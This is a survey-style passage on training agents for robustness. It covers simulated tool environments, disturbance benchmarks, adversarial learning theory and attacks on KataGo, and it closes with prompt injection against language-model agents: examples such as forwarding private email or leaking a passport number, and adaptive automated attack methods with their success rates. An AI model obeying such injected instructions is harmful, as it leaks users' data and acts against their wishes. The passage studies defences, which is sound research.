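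An agent can learn well even from an inaccurate simulation. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks, one with o4-mini simulating the software and the other in the software used for the test. The version trained with o4-mini completed 64.7% of tasks that involved two applications and 34.5% of those that involved three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for the other version. Most of the published two-application scores are multiples of 1/51, so the two-application difference is probably just two tasks, but training with o4-mini worked at least as well as training in the original software. Li and colleagues point out that the original software gave short, fixed error messages, while o4-mini explained what was wrong, for example that a meeting overlapped with lunch. The simulation may have helped because it differed from the original, much as some game-playing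 agents learned better without noise.

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of environment directly. They trained agents on the same tasks and tools, with either code or GPT-5 providing the responses, and also tested agents from EnvScaler, another system that writes services as code. These are the scores for the 8B agent:

| Training | Function calling (BFCL) | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Real servers (MCP-Universe) |
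|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Services played by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |

Agents trained in Agent World Model's coded services outperformed agents trained in services simulated by GPT-5 on all three tests, and this held for the 4B and 14B agents too. Coded services are also cheaper to run. GPT-5 would need to generate about 8,700 responses for every training update, assuming 1,024 attempts with 8.5 calls each, the average for a stronger model on these tasks. Agents trained with EnvScaler did best on the customer service test, but Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's starting tasks overlapped with that test.

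MCP-Universe, in the last column, is the closest to deployment because it uses real servers for maps, financial data and web browsing. After training in simulated services, the agent completed 20 of its 179 tasks instead of 12 (11.2%, up from 6.7%). The training therefore helped with real services, but the agent still failed nearly nine tasks in ten.

Castellani and colleagues report that their 4B model's score rose from 76.1% to 81.3% on API-Bank, which contains working versions of 73 commonly used services. However, the model learned by imitating a 120B model's attempts at the simulated tasks, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's skill rather than from the simulated tools.

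Bug counts and simulator accuracy don't measure how closely a simulated service resembles the live one. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) reports that researchers have established ways to check whether an environment is correct but have done much less work on measuring its fidelity.

### Simulated users

Many agents also have to talk to people, who are harder to simulate than software, but both training and testing now often rely on simulated users. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer. Li, Inan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in this role, so their scores measure how well agents serve customers as GPT-4.1 portrays them. Real customers may be vaguer or angrier, or change their minds.

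Simulated users also make it hard to measure the performance gap. Li, Inan and colleagues did not compare real and simulated training on τ²-bench, because even its "real" environment needs a simulated customer.

### Environments that adapt to the agent

Training on a fixed set of services wastes some tasks. If all 16 attempts at a task earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. Each agent in Wang and colleagues' study left about a quarter of the tasks unsolved throughout training. Other tasks become too easy as the agent improves.

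Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have a single language model both write the environments and learn to solve them. For each environment, the model also writes a hint that explains the main idea without giving the answer. The agent attempts the task with and without the hint, and the difference between its average returns serves as an estimate of regret:

$$r_D = \bar r_{\text{with hint}} - \bar r_{\text{without hint}}$$

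On one audio-adjustment task, the average return was 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, a difference of 0.35. As with PAIRED, the designer gains nothing from trivial or impossible tasks. A larger part of its reward depends on difficulty and is highest for environments where the agent succeeds 40–60% of the time.

Models that write their own training material tend to repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore give the designer passages from a large collection of documents. On a diversity measure where 1 means every environment is different, generated games scored 0.68 with these passages and 0.04 without them.

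For tool use, the designer writes a set of tools, the data behind them and three to five user instructions that arrive one at a time. The agent earns a reward only if it carries out every instruction. This training raised a 30B model's score from 49.0 to 54.7 on multi-turn function calling, from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench, and from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, the test whose tasks most resemble the generated ones.

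It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the adaptation. For tool use, Liu and colleagues compared their scores with those in other teams' papers, which used different training data and sometimes different starting models. Their game experiments are better evidence because the team retrained the alternatives from the same starting model. With adaptation, the 30B model averaged 58.3 on eight reasoning tests, compared with 53.0 after training on the best fixed set of environments.

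### How agents cope with disturbances

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 tasks and on altered versions of them. It used 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a fault that developers had reported in real software or on a published study. Most of these edited the request or the list of tools. To imitate a failed call, the benchmark intercepted the model's first call, returned an error message and gave the model another turn.

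| Disturbance | Example | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors in the request | 3 points |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 15 points |
| Transition | The first call times out | 29 points |
| Reward | A misleading name or description of cost or speed | 41 points |

The reward disturbances change what the agent reads about cost and speed, not the reward itself, so one could just as well call this an observation problem. A typical mistake was to choose a tool whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast, although its description listed a higher cost. The result shows that names easily mislead these models, but it provides little evidence about how they handle costs they can't see.

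Larger models were not reliably better at recovering from failed calls. Accuracy after a failure, calculated by subtracting the drop from the undisturbed score, was 38% for both the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3. MUA-RL, a family of Qwen3-based models trained in conversations with simulated users, reached 45% at 8B and 47% at 32B, but at 14B it reached 43%, compared with 50% for plain Qwen3. These tests involve no conversation, so they don't measure whether simulated users taught the models to deal with people.

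### Randomized training for tool use

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomization to a 3B model. They replaced each of the roughly 4,000 clean tasks in an existing training recipe with a disturbed version, using the 16 kinds of observation, action and reward disturbance. They kept the algorithm and its settings the same and left failed calls out of training.

Accuracy on disturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, while accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same (63.8% to 64.3%). The drop caused by reward disturbances shrank from 45.0 points to 33.1. The drop caused by duplicate tools didn't shrink, perhaps because a model this small can't learn to tell the duplicates apart.

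The drop after failed calls shrank from 31.5 points to 23.1, although the model had never met a failed call in training. The scores of other 3B models from the same starting point help to explain this:

| Training of the 3B model | Clean tasks | After a failed call |
|---|---|---|
| No special training for tools | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitating correct examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
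| Reinforcement learning on disturbed tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The model trained on correct examples almost never recovered from a failure. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks avoided most of that damage, but the resulting model still scored somewhat lower after a failure than the starting model. Only training on disturbed tasks raised that score above the starting model's. Both the training method and the data therefore mattered, and a developer who looked only at scores on clean tasks would have seen little difference between the four models.

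Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. With six kinds of failure and 199 tasks, each model faced 1,194 failed calls. The model that trained on clean tasks gave up after 380 of them, while the one that trained on disturbed tasks gave up after about 240. The second model made slightly more wrong calls, but about 100 more correct ones.

The test always rewards a correct second call, so it can overstate the value of retrying. If a payment request times out, the first attempt may still have gone through, and retrying could charge the customer twice. An agent for real services has to learn when to check whether the first call succeeded before trying again.

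Zhou and colleagues also tested how well randomization protects against disturbances that designers leave out of training. Training on observation and action disturbances alone raised accuracy on reward disturbances from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included reward disturbances raised it to 30.3%. Training without reward disturbances therefore produced about a third of the gain from training with them.

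These results support borrowing domain randomization from robotics, but they come from one small model and short tasks. The tasks involve only one exchange with the user, so they don't show whether errors build up over a long job or whether the agent can correct them by asking a question. All of the 21 models except o4-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, have at most 32 billion parameters, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to the strongest agents of 2026. The faults are also accidental, unlike instructions that an attacker hides in a tool's output.

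### Agents that read a screen

The ranking of disturbances changes when the agent works through a screen. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open agents, also with no more than 32 billion parameters, that look at a screenshot and choose where to tap. Their success rates on 116 phone tasks fell by 13 to 36 points under 24 kinds of disturbance.

Changes to what the agent saw, such as larger text or a rotated screen, hurt performance the most overall. Agents often tapped where a button would normally be, missed it and tapped the same place again. Larger text can move the target for an agent that has to aim at a point on the screen, whereas a typing error rarely hides the meaning from an agent that reads text.

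Delayed or ignored taps did the least damage, because the agents tended to repeat a tap when nothing happened. *AgentRobustBench* would probably count many of these faults as transitions, which is another reason not to compare the categories too closely.

Pop-ups and other interruptions lowered the agents' task completion rates by anywhere from about 2 to 30 points. Some agents closed a pop-up and carried on, while others worked through its menus until they had used up most of their steps. The agent with the smallest drop completed only 43% of tasks without interruptions, so its rate had less room to fall. Some agents closed the pop-up correctly but then failed a task they had completed without it, apparently because they had lost track of what they were doing.

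Liu and colleagues then added a monitor that checks for these patterns while the agent works and prompts it to recover, without further training. With the monitor, agents completed some of the tasks they had failed, including some on undisturbed phones. The disturbances had therefore exposed weaknesses that also affected the agents in ordinary use.

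## What changes in theory when the environment responds to the agent

A fraudster may time an attack to do the most damage, whereas a payment service that times out by accident does so regardless of the damage. Worst-case training prepares a system for environments picked by an imagined opponent. Whether this also prepares it for a real opponent depends on when that opponent chooses and what they know by then.

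### Four kinds of environment

An environment may be fixed before the agent starts, like the friction of a floor. It may change independently of the agent, as the weather does. An opponent may know the agent's policy and everything that has happened so far, but have to choose its move before seeing the agent's next action, like a goalkeeper who has studied a penalty taker but must dive before the kick. Or the opponent may see each action before responding, like a thief who watches which door the guard takes.

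Suppose that in the two-action example an opponent resets $p$ to 0 or 1 at every visit to the start, knowing the policy and the history but not the next coin flip. When $p$ was fixed, a policy that flips a coin for its first action and then keeps to whichever action the outcome favoured had a return of 4.29. Against the opponent, it still succeeds half the time in the first round, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, but the opponent can predict every later action and make it fail, so the total return is also 0.45. An agent that flips a coin in every round still earns 2.37, because half its flips are right whatever the opponent does. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can also set $p$ by a coin flip, and then any action succeeds half the time.

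The table gives the lowest return each policy can get:

| How $p$ is set to 0 or 1 | Keeps to first outcome | Flips a coin every round | Best guarantee of any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before the start | 4.29 | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Every round, on a timetable fixed in advance | 0.45 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Every round, by an opponent who knows the policy and history | 0.45 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Every round, by an opponent who has seen the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

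A fixed schedule for $p$ can do as much damage as the opponent who watches the agent. If $p$ is 1 in the first round and 0 ever after, the first outcome always favors action 1, which then always fails. But an indifferent environment would follow that schedule only by chance. If $p$ instead has a 1% chance of switching between rounds, the same policy earns 4.10 on average. An agent that treated this environment as hostile and chose by coin flip would earn more than 40% less.

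An opponent can exploit anything that makes the agent's next action predictable, including what the agent has learned. Randomizing protects the agent only if the opponent can't see the result before moving, so the order of moves matters a great deal. The agent can guarantee 4.74 if it sees $p$ before acting, 2.37 if neither side sees the other's choice, and nothing if the opponent moves last.

### Stochastic games

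Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In the two-player, zero-sum version, both players choose actions at each step, their choices determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Grand-Clément shows that robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty sets are games of this kind, in which the second player chooses the transition probabilities.

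If the opponent sees the agent's action before choosing its own, the players take turns, which corresponds to an sa-rectangular set. If the opponent sees the state but not the action, the two choose simultaneously, which corresponds to an s-rectangular set, and the agent may have to randomize.

In both cases, memory can't raise the agent's guarantee, because the opponent's past choices don't restrict the next one. The robust Bellman equation then gives the best guarantee, even if the original set wasn't rectangular. Rectangularity correctly describes an opponent who can choose afresh at every visit, though it was unrealistic for a floor. Grand-Clément points out that the problem is in this respect easier when the transitions change than when they are unknown but fixed.

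The opponent may also have to choose the environment before seeing the current state. The opponent's problem then resembles a POMDP, and changing the environment over time can be worse for the agent than any fixed choice. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and an agent with no decisions to make earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One environment always sends it to the first state, and the other always sends it to the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent earns at least 4.99 under either environment or any fixed mixture of them. If the opponent alternates between the two environments, the agent changes state at every step and earns nothing.

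### Learning without becoming predictable

Always flipping a coin is safe, but it wastes the opportunity if $p$ never changes. An agent can keep most of the protection and still learn by shifting its probabilities gradually:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Afterwards, multiply each action's weight by $e^{-\eta c}$, where $c$ is the loss that action would have brought, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a small positive number.

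The usual measure here is regret against the best fixed action, meaning how much more the agent would have earned by taking the best single action in every round. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, use a variant of this method whose regret after $T$ rounds with $N$ actions is at most

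$$4\sqrt{T\log N} + \log N$$

when the losses don't depend on the agent's past choices. With two actions, that is 34 after 100 rounds and 334 after 10,000, so the average loss per round falls from 0.34 to 0.033. In the two-action example with $p$ at 0 or 1, one action is right whenever the other is wrong, so the better one succeeds in at least half the rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent can therefore expect at least 4,666 successes on any timetable and at least 9,666 if $p$ stays fixed.

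The variant is unsafe against an opponent who can see its past actions. To avoid frequent switching, it usually repeats its last action. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the chance of a switch is below 1% per round, so an opponent who saw the last action could predict the next one over 99% of the time. Drawing a fresh action every round, as in step 2, removes this weakness.

These methods also require the agent to learn how the other actions would have done. In an adversarial bandit problem, it sees only the result of the action it took. It can divide the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that action to get an estimate that is correct on average. Regret still grows as the square root of time, but it now grows roughly as the square root of the number of actions rather than of its logarithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) notes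 that this makes the guarantee useless when the agent must choose among a very large number of policies.

Low regret against the best fixed action can also be misleading, because regret compares the agent with a fixed action on the values of $p$ that actually occurred. If the agent had taken action 1 every time, the opponent would have responded with different values. The comparison may therefore use a score that no agent could have earned, or miss an action that would have brought a better response.

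### When the opponent controls the transitions

In an MDP, an action also affects which states the agent reaches later, and learning against an adversary can become impossibly slow. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves that if an adversary chooses the transitions and rewards for each of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, regret against the best fixed policy can be as large as a constant times

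$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\right\}$$

The proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock, where one hidden sequence of $H$ two-way choices gives a slightly better chance of reward. The adversary scrambles the states in each episode, so the next state looks like a coin flip whatever the agent does. The agent gets no clues along the way and has to treat each of the $2^H$ sequences as a separate action. With 20 steps, there are about a million sequences, and regret can grow linearly for about the first million episodes.

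Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get a much better result under favourable conditions. The adversary must not react to the agent, and the agent must learn the full transition probabilities and losses after every step. The effect of the starting state must also fade quickly under every policy, by a factor of $e$ every $\tau$ steps. Regret against the best of $|\Pi|$ policies is then at most

$$(4 + 2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log|\Pi|} + \log|\Pi|$$

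With 100 policies and a million steps, this comes to 0.026 per step for $\tau = 2$ but 0.44 for $\tau = 10$. An agent whose mistakes have lasting effects has only a weak guarantee, even if it sees everything. The combination lock is even harder, because the agent sees only its own path and a wrong choice spoils the rest of the episode.

### Training against an opponent that improves

Designers can seldom train an agent against the real opponent. In self-play, the agent instead trains against a copy of itself or another learner, so the opponent improves as the agent does. The agent starts with an opponent it can sometimes beat and keeps facing harder ones.

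Self-play can cycle, however. In the two-action example, suppose each side always switches to the best response to the other's latest policy. The agent takes action 1, the opponent learns to set $p = 0$, the agent switches to action 2, the opponent sets $p = 1$, and so on. Every version of the agent beats the opponent it trained against and loses to the next one. Over the whole cycle, though, the agent takes each action half the time, and mixing the actions in those proportions gives the safe coin-flipping policy.

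This is an instance of a general result for zero-sum games. If each player's average regret against the best fixed strategy is at most $\varepsilon$, the average of the agent's strategies guarantees a payoff within $2\varepsilon$ of the most that any strategy can guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the averaged agent in the two-action example would succeed in at least 48% of rounds against any opponent who can't see its next action. The guarantee applies to the average, not to the latest version of the agent, which is a reason to keep earlier opponents in training.

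As with the adversaries in robust training, the guarantee covers only moves that the training opponent could make. A policy that is safe against all those moves may still do poorly against a weak opponent, as the coin-flipper does if $p$ stays at 1.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that finding the best response to an opponent whose behaviour depends on the history of play can be as hard as learning parities with noise, a problem for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. In that problem, each example is a string of zeros and ones, labelled by whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. The learner has to find those positions even though some of the labels are wrong.

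### Environments that respond without hostility

Many environments respond to a system without trying to defeat it. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be slow, drivers avoid it and the road becomes faster. Perdomo and colleagues named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Deploying a model with parameters $\phi$ produces data from a distribution $D(\phi)$, which depends on the model. Developers often respond by retraining on the new data:

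$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi_t)}\bigl[\ell(\phi, z)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error on an example $z$. The process has settled when retraining no longer changes the model. At that point, the model is the best one for the data it produces.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives a condition under which this is certain to happen. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. Let $c$ be the smallest curvature of the error as the model changes, and let $\beta$ limit how fast the slope of the error changes with the model or the data. Retraining settles on a single model if

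$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{\beta}$$

For squared error in predicting a single number, $c/\beta = 1$. Suppose a trip takes 40 minutes when the app predicts 40, and each extra minute in the prediction shortens the real trip by half a minute, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If the app predicts 50, trips take 35 minutes. Repeated retraining then gives predictions of 35, 42.5 and 38.75, which eventually settle at 40. If each extra minute instead shortens the trip by 1.2 minutes, so $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the predictions are 50, 28, 54.4 and 22.7, and the swings keep growing.

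*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated gradient steps can also fail to settle once $\varepsilon$ reaches $c/\beta$, whatever the step sizes. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the curvature condition, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces it with a stricter assumption about how the data respond to the model.

Sharp decision rules cause a different problem. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), the data often change abruptly when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, and there may then be no stable model. Suppose the app diverts traffic whenever it predicts a trip of more than 40 minutes, and the trip takes 30 minutes with the diversion and 50 without it. No single prediction can then be accurate, because predicting more than 40 minutes leads to a 30-minute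 trip and predicting 40 or less leads to a 50-minute trip.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one, and the most accurate model may not be desirable. Suppose that predicting a student's chance of passing as $q$ changes the real chance to $0.2 + 0.6q$, because teachers give more help to students they expect to pass. Retraining settles at $q = 0.5$, where the average squared error is 0.25. A model that predicts certain failure lowers the chance of passing to 20% and has an error of only 0.2. Predicting certain success raises the chance to 80% and has the same error, so average squared error doesn't distinguish between these two models, even though the second is better for students.

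The drivers or teachers respond to the model, so developers can't treat them as fixed and have to measure the response or at least limit how quickly they change the model. Treating the drivers or teachers as opponents would be too pessimistic, since their responses can help.

### Describing only part of the environment

Learning theory often assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this assumption is especially doubtful when the environment contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other uses some strategy from a certain set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may not belong to the set. If it doesn't, and Alice uses it, Bob's assumption about her is false.

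*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets the agent's models leave some things unspecified. A model $M$ gives each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution from that set and may base the choice on the whole history. In one example, a household robot uses ordinary probabilities for objects but only a set of possibilities for people, whose behaviour may depend on the robot's earlier actions.

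They measure regret against the best guarantee that the true model allows:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = T\,\max_{a}\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\bigl[r(a,o)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $r$ the reward. The agent has to do about as well as someone who knew the restrictions on the adversary but not the adversary's choices. This standard is less demanding than matching the best fixed policy in hindsight, and it avoids regret that grows exponentially with episode length.

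In the two-action example, an agent might consider three models: $p$ is always at least 0.8, $p$ is always at most 0.2, or $p$ can be anything. The first two each guarantee an 80% success rate, and the third guarantees 50%. If $p$ moves between 0.8 and 1 in response to the agent, the first and third models are both true. Low regret then requires the agent to match the better guarantee, so its success rate must approach at least 80%. If an opponent uses the whole range of $p$, only the third model is true and the agent needs only 50%. The agent can therefore benefit from whatever regularity the environment has without assuming that the rest is regular or that all of it is hostile.

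For robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has regret of at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. An earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is better in the long run. With rewards on the same scale, it becomes smaller once $T$ exceeds roughly $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

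The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a computer can handle in polynomial time, with regret still growing roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Actions and outcomes are points in balls, rewards are linear, and linear equations restrict the average outcome the adversary can produce. In a simpler version of their method, whose regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, the agent works in blocks:

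1. It picks the action with the best guarantee under its current guess about what the adversary can do, or tests an action for which the guess allows no outcome.
2. It repeats that action for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average falls outside its guess, it widens the guess to include it.

The agent never has to discover everything the adversary could do, because options the adversary never uses don't reduce the agent's reward. But Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small extensions of the special case are NP-hard, so a general method of this kind is unlikely to be fast enough for something as complicated as a household robot.

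## Experiments against adaptive opponents

In theory, self-play in a zero-sum game can produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The board game Go is a favourable place to test this because it is zero-sum, an opponent can make only legal moves, and the best programs have become stronger than any human by playing against themselves.

### A Go program that loses to weak players

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and it normally uses the network to search ahead before each move. The researchers trained opponents against frozen copies of KataGo, so only the opponents could adapt.

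One opponent, trained with only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule against ending the game early, this opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then trained another opponent against the patched KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training took. This opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing with 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

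Yet this opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a closed ring. The opponent plays so that KataGo builds such a group, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the threat until one move before the capture.

Self-play does little to correct this mistake, probably because KataGo's copy misevaluates the same positions and doesn't play toward them. A weakness that rarely comes up in self-play barely affects KataGo's average result there, but an opponent who can exploit it in every game will always win.

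People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the opponent's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The professional Shin Jin-seo also beat KataGo, 2–1 in 2026, but apparently by ordinary good play and with a two-stone head start of his own.

More search makes KataGo harder to exploit, but it isn't a practical fix. With ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

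### Three attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent lost all 50 games against a version with just 32 steps of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, using about half as much compute as before, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 steps.

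Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had trained for longer, along with two others:

- **Practice on known positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding positions from attacks that people or programs had found, while most of its training remained ordinary self-play.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an attacker until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They did this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
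- **A different network.** KataGo's usual network is convolutional, which means that it builds up its view of the board from small areas. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

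| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, another attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
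| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of its games found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Training this attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. All the other attackers in the table used variants of the ring attack.

After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker, but it didn't recognise new variants. Tseng and colleagues say that human novices can easily learn to defend against the attack. KataGo apparently learned to handle the examples it had seen without learning the general idea.

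The transformer result suggests that the weakness doesn't come from the convolutional network, and the researchers consider self-play a likely cause. KataGo's developers have since added support for transformers, but this result gives little reason to expect that a transformer alone will remove the weakness.

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to find many different attacks, or training against a population of opponents instead of a single copy.

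### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A language-model agent often has to read text from strangers, such as emails and web pages. An attacker can hide instructions in this text, a technique called prompt injection. For example, when a user asks for a summary of new emails, one email may contain an instruction to forward private messages to the attacker. The agent may obey because current models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text they are only supposed to read.

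An attacker can study an agent after its release and change the text of an attack until it works. A fixed test measures how often an agent resists existing attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the agent's defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that published defences with low attack success rates on fixed tests generally did far worse against attackers who adapted to them.

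### Training against automated attackers

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attackers to train Gemini 2.5. The attackers looked for injections that worked in a wide range of simulated conversations. The researchers then trained Gemini on responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

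On a fixed test of 1,799 prompts, with injections that the attackers had developed against the older Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then let three automated attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5. The attacker's aim was to make the model send out a user's passport number:

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
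|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Each figure is for the best injection the method found, tested on new conversations without the extra safeguards in Google's products. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results also measure how well the training carried over to a new tool.

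The average drop is 47 percentage points, but an attacker can choose the most effective method. Against that method, the risk fell by roughly half for email and hardly changed for the calendar. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

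Anthropic also trains its Claude models on injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for refusing to comply. In November 2025, it tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. When the models were tested on their own, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards around the model, including classifiers that scan incoming text for injections, lowered these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%, which reduced successful attacks more than the change of model did.

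An attacker who gets more attempts is much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be 99%. The measured figure is lower, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

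An attack's success also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Results later in 2026 were much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results from a single benchmark:

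| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark, the best non-Claude model | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

With one attempt, the rate fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. The two GPT models scored almost the same, so a newer model isn't necessarily much more resistant.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The test sets no such limit for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that three of the company's 2026 models resisted every attack in a test first developed for the browser agent's pilot.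 That test can no longer distinguish between the models, so developers need harder ones to measure further progress.

### Raising the attacker's cost

One reading of these experiments is that developers should keep finding attacks and training against them, because each round makes the next attack harder to find, even if the agent never becomes immune. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) argues for this approach. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, then trained its browser agent to resist the attacks that the attacker found. In one of these attacks, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

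OpenAI's own attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which users can't, so OpenAI can hope to find many weaknesses before outside attackers do. But OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after training, so readers can't tell how much the training helped. It says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

Some evidence for this reading comes from the related problem of users trying to get a model to produce harmful answers. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. For one model, the success rates of three existing adaptive attack methods fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, from 48.8% to 10.0%, and from 61.6% to 25.3% after this training.

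The Go experiments also offer some support. Against a KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence and used 4,096 steps of search, the separately trained attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate. Wang and colleagues also found that after the developers' first repair, the attacker needed more compute for each gain in win rate. They think that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much compute to be practical.

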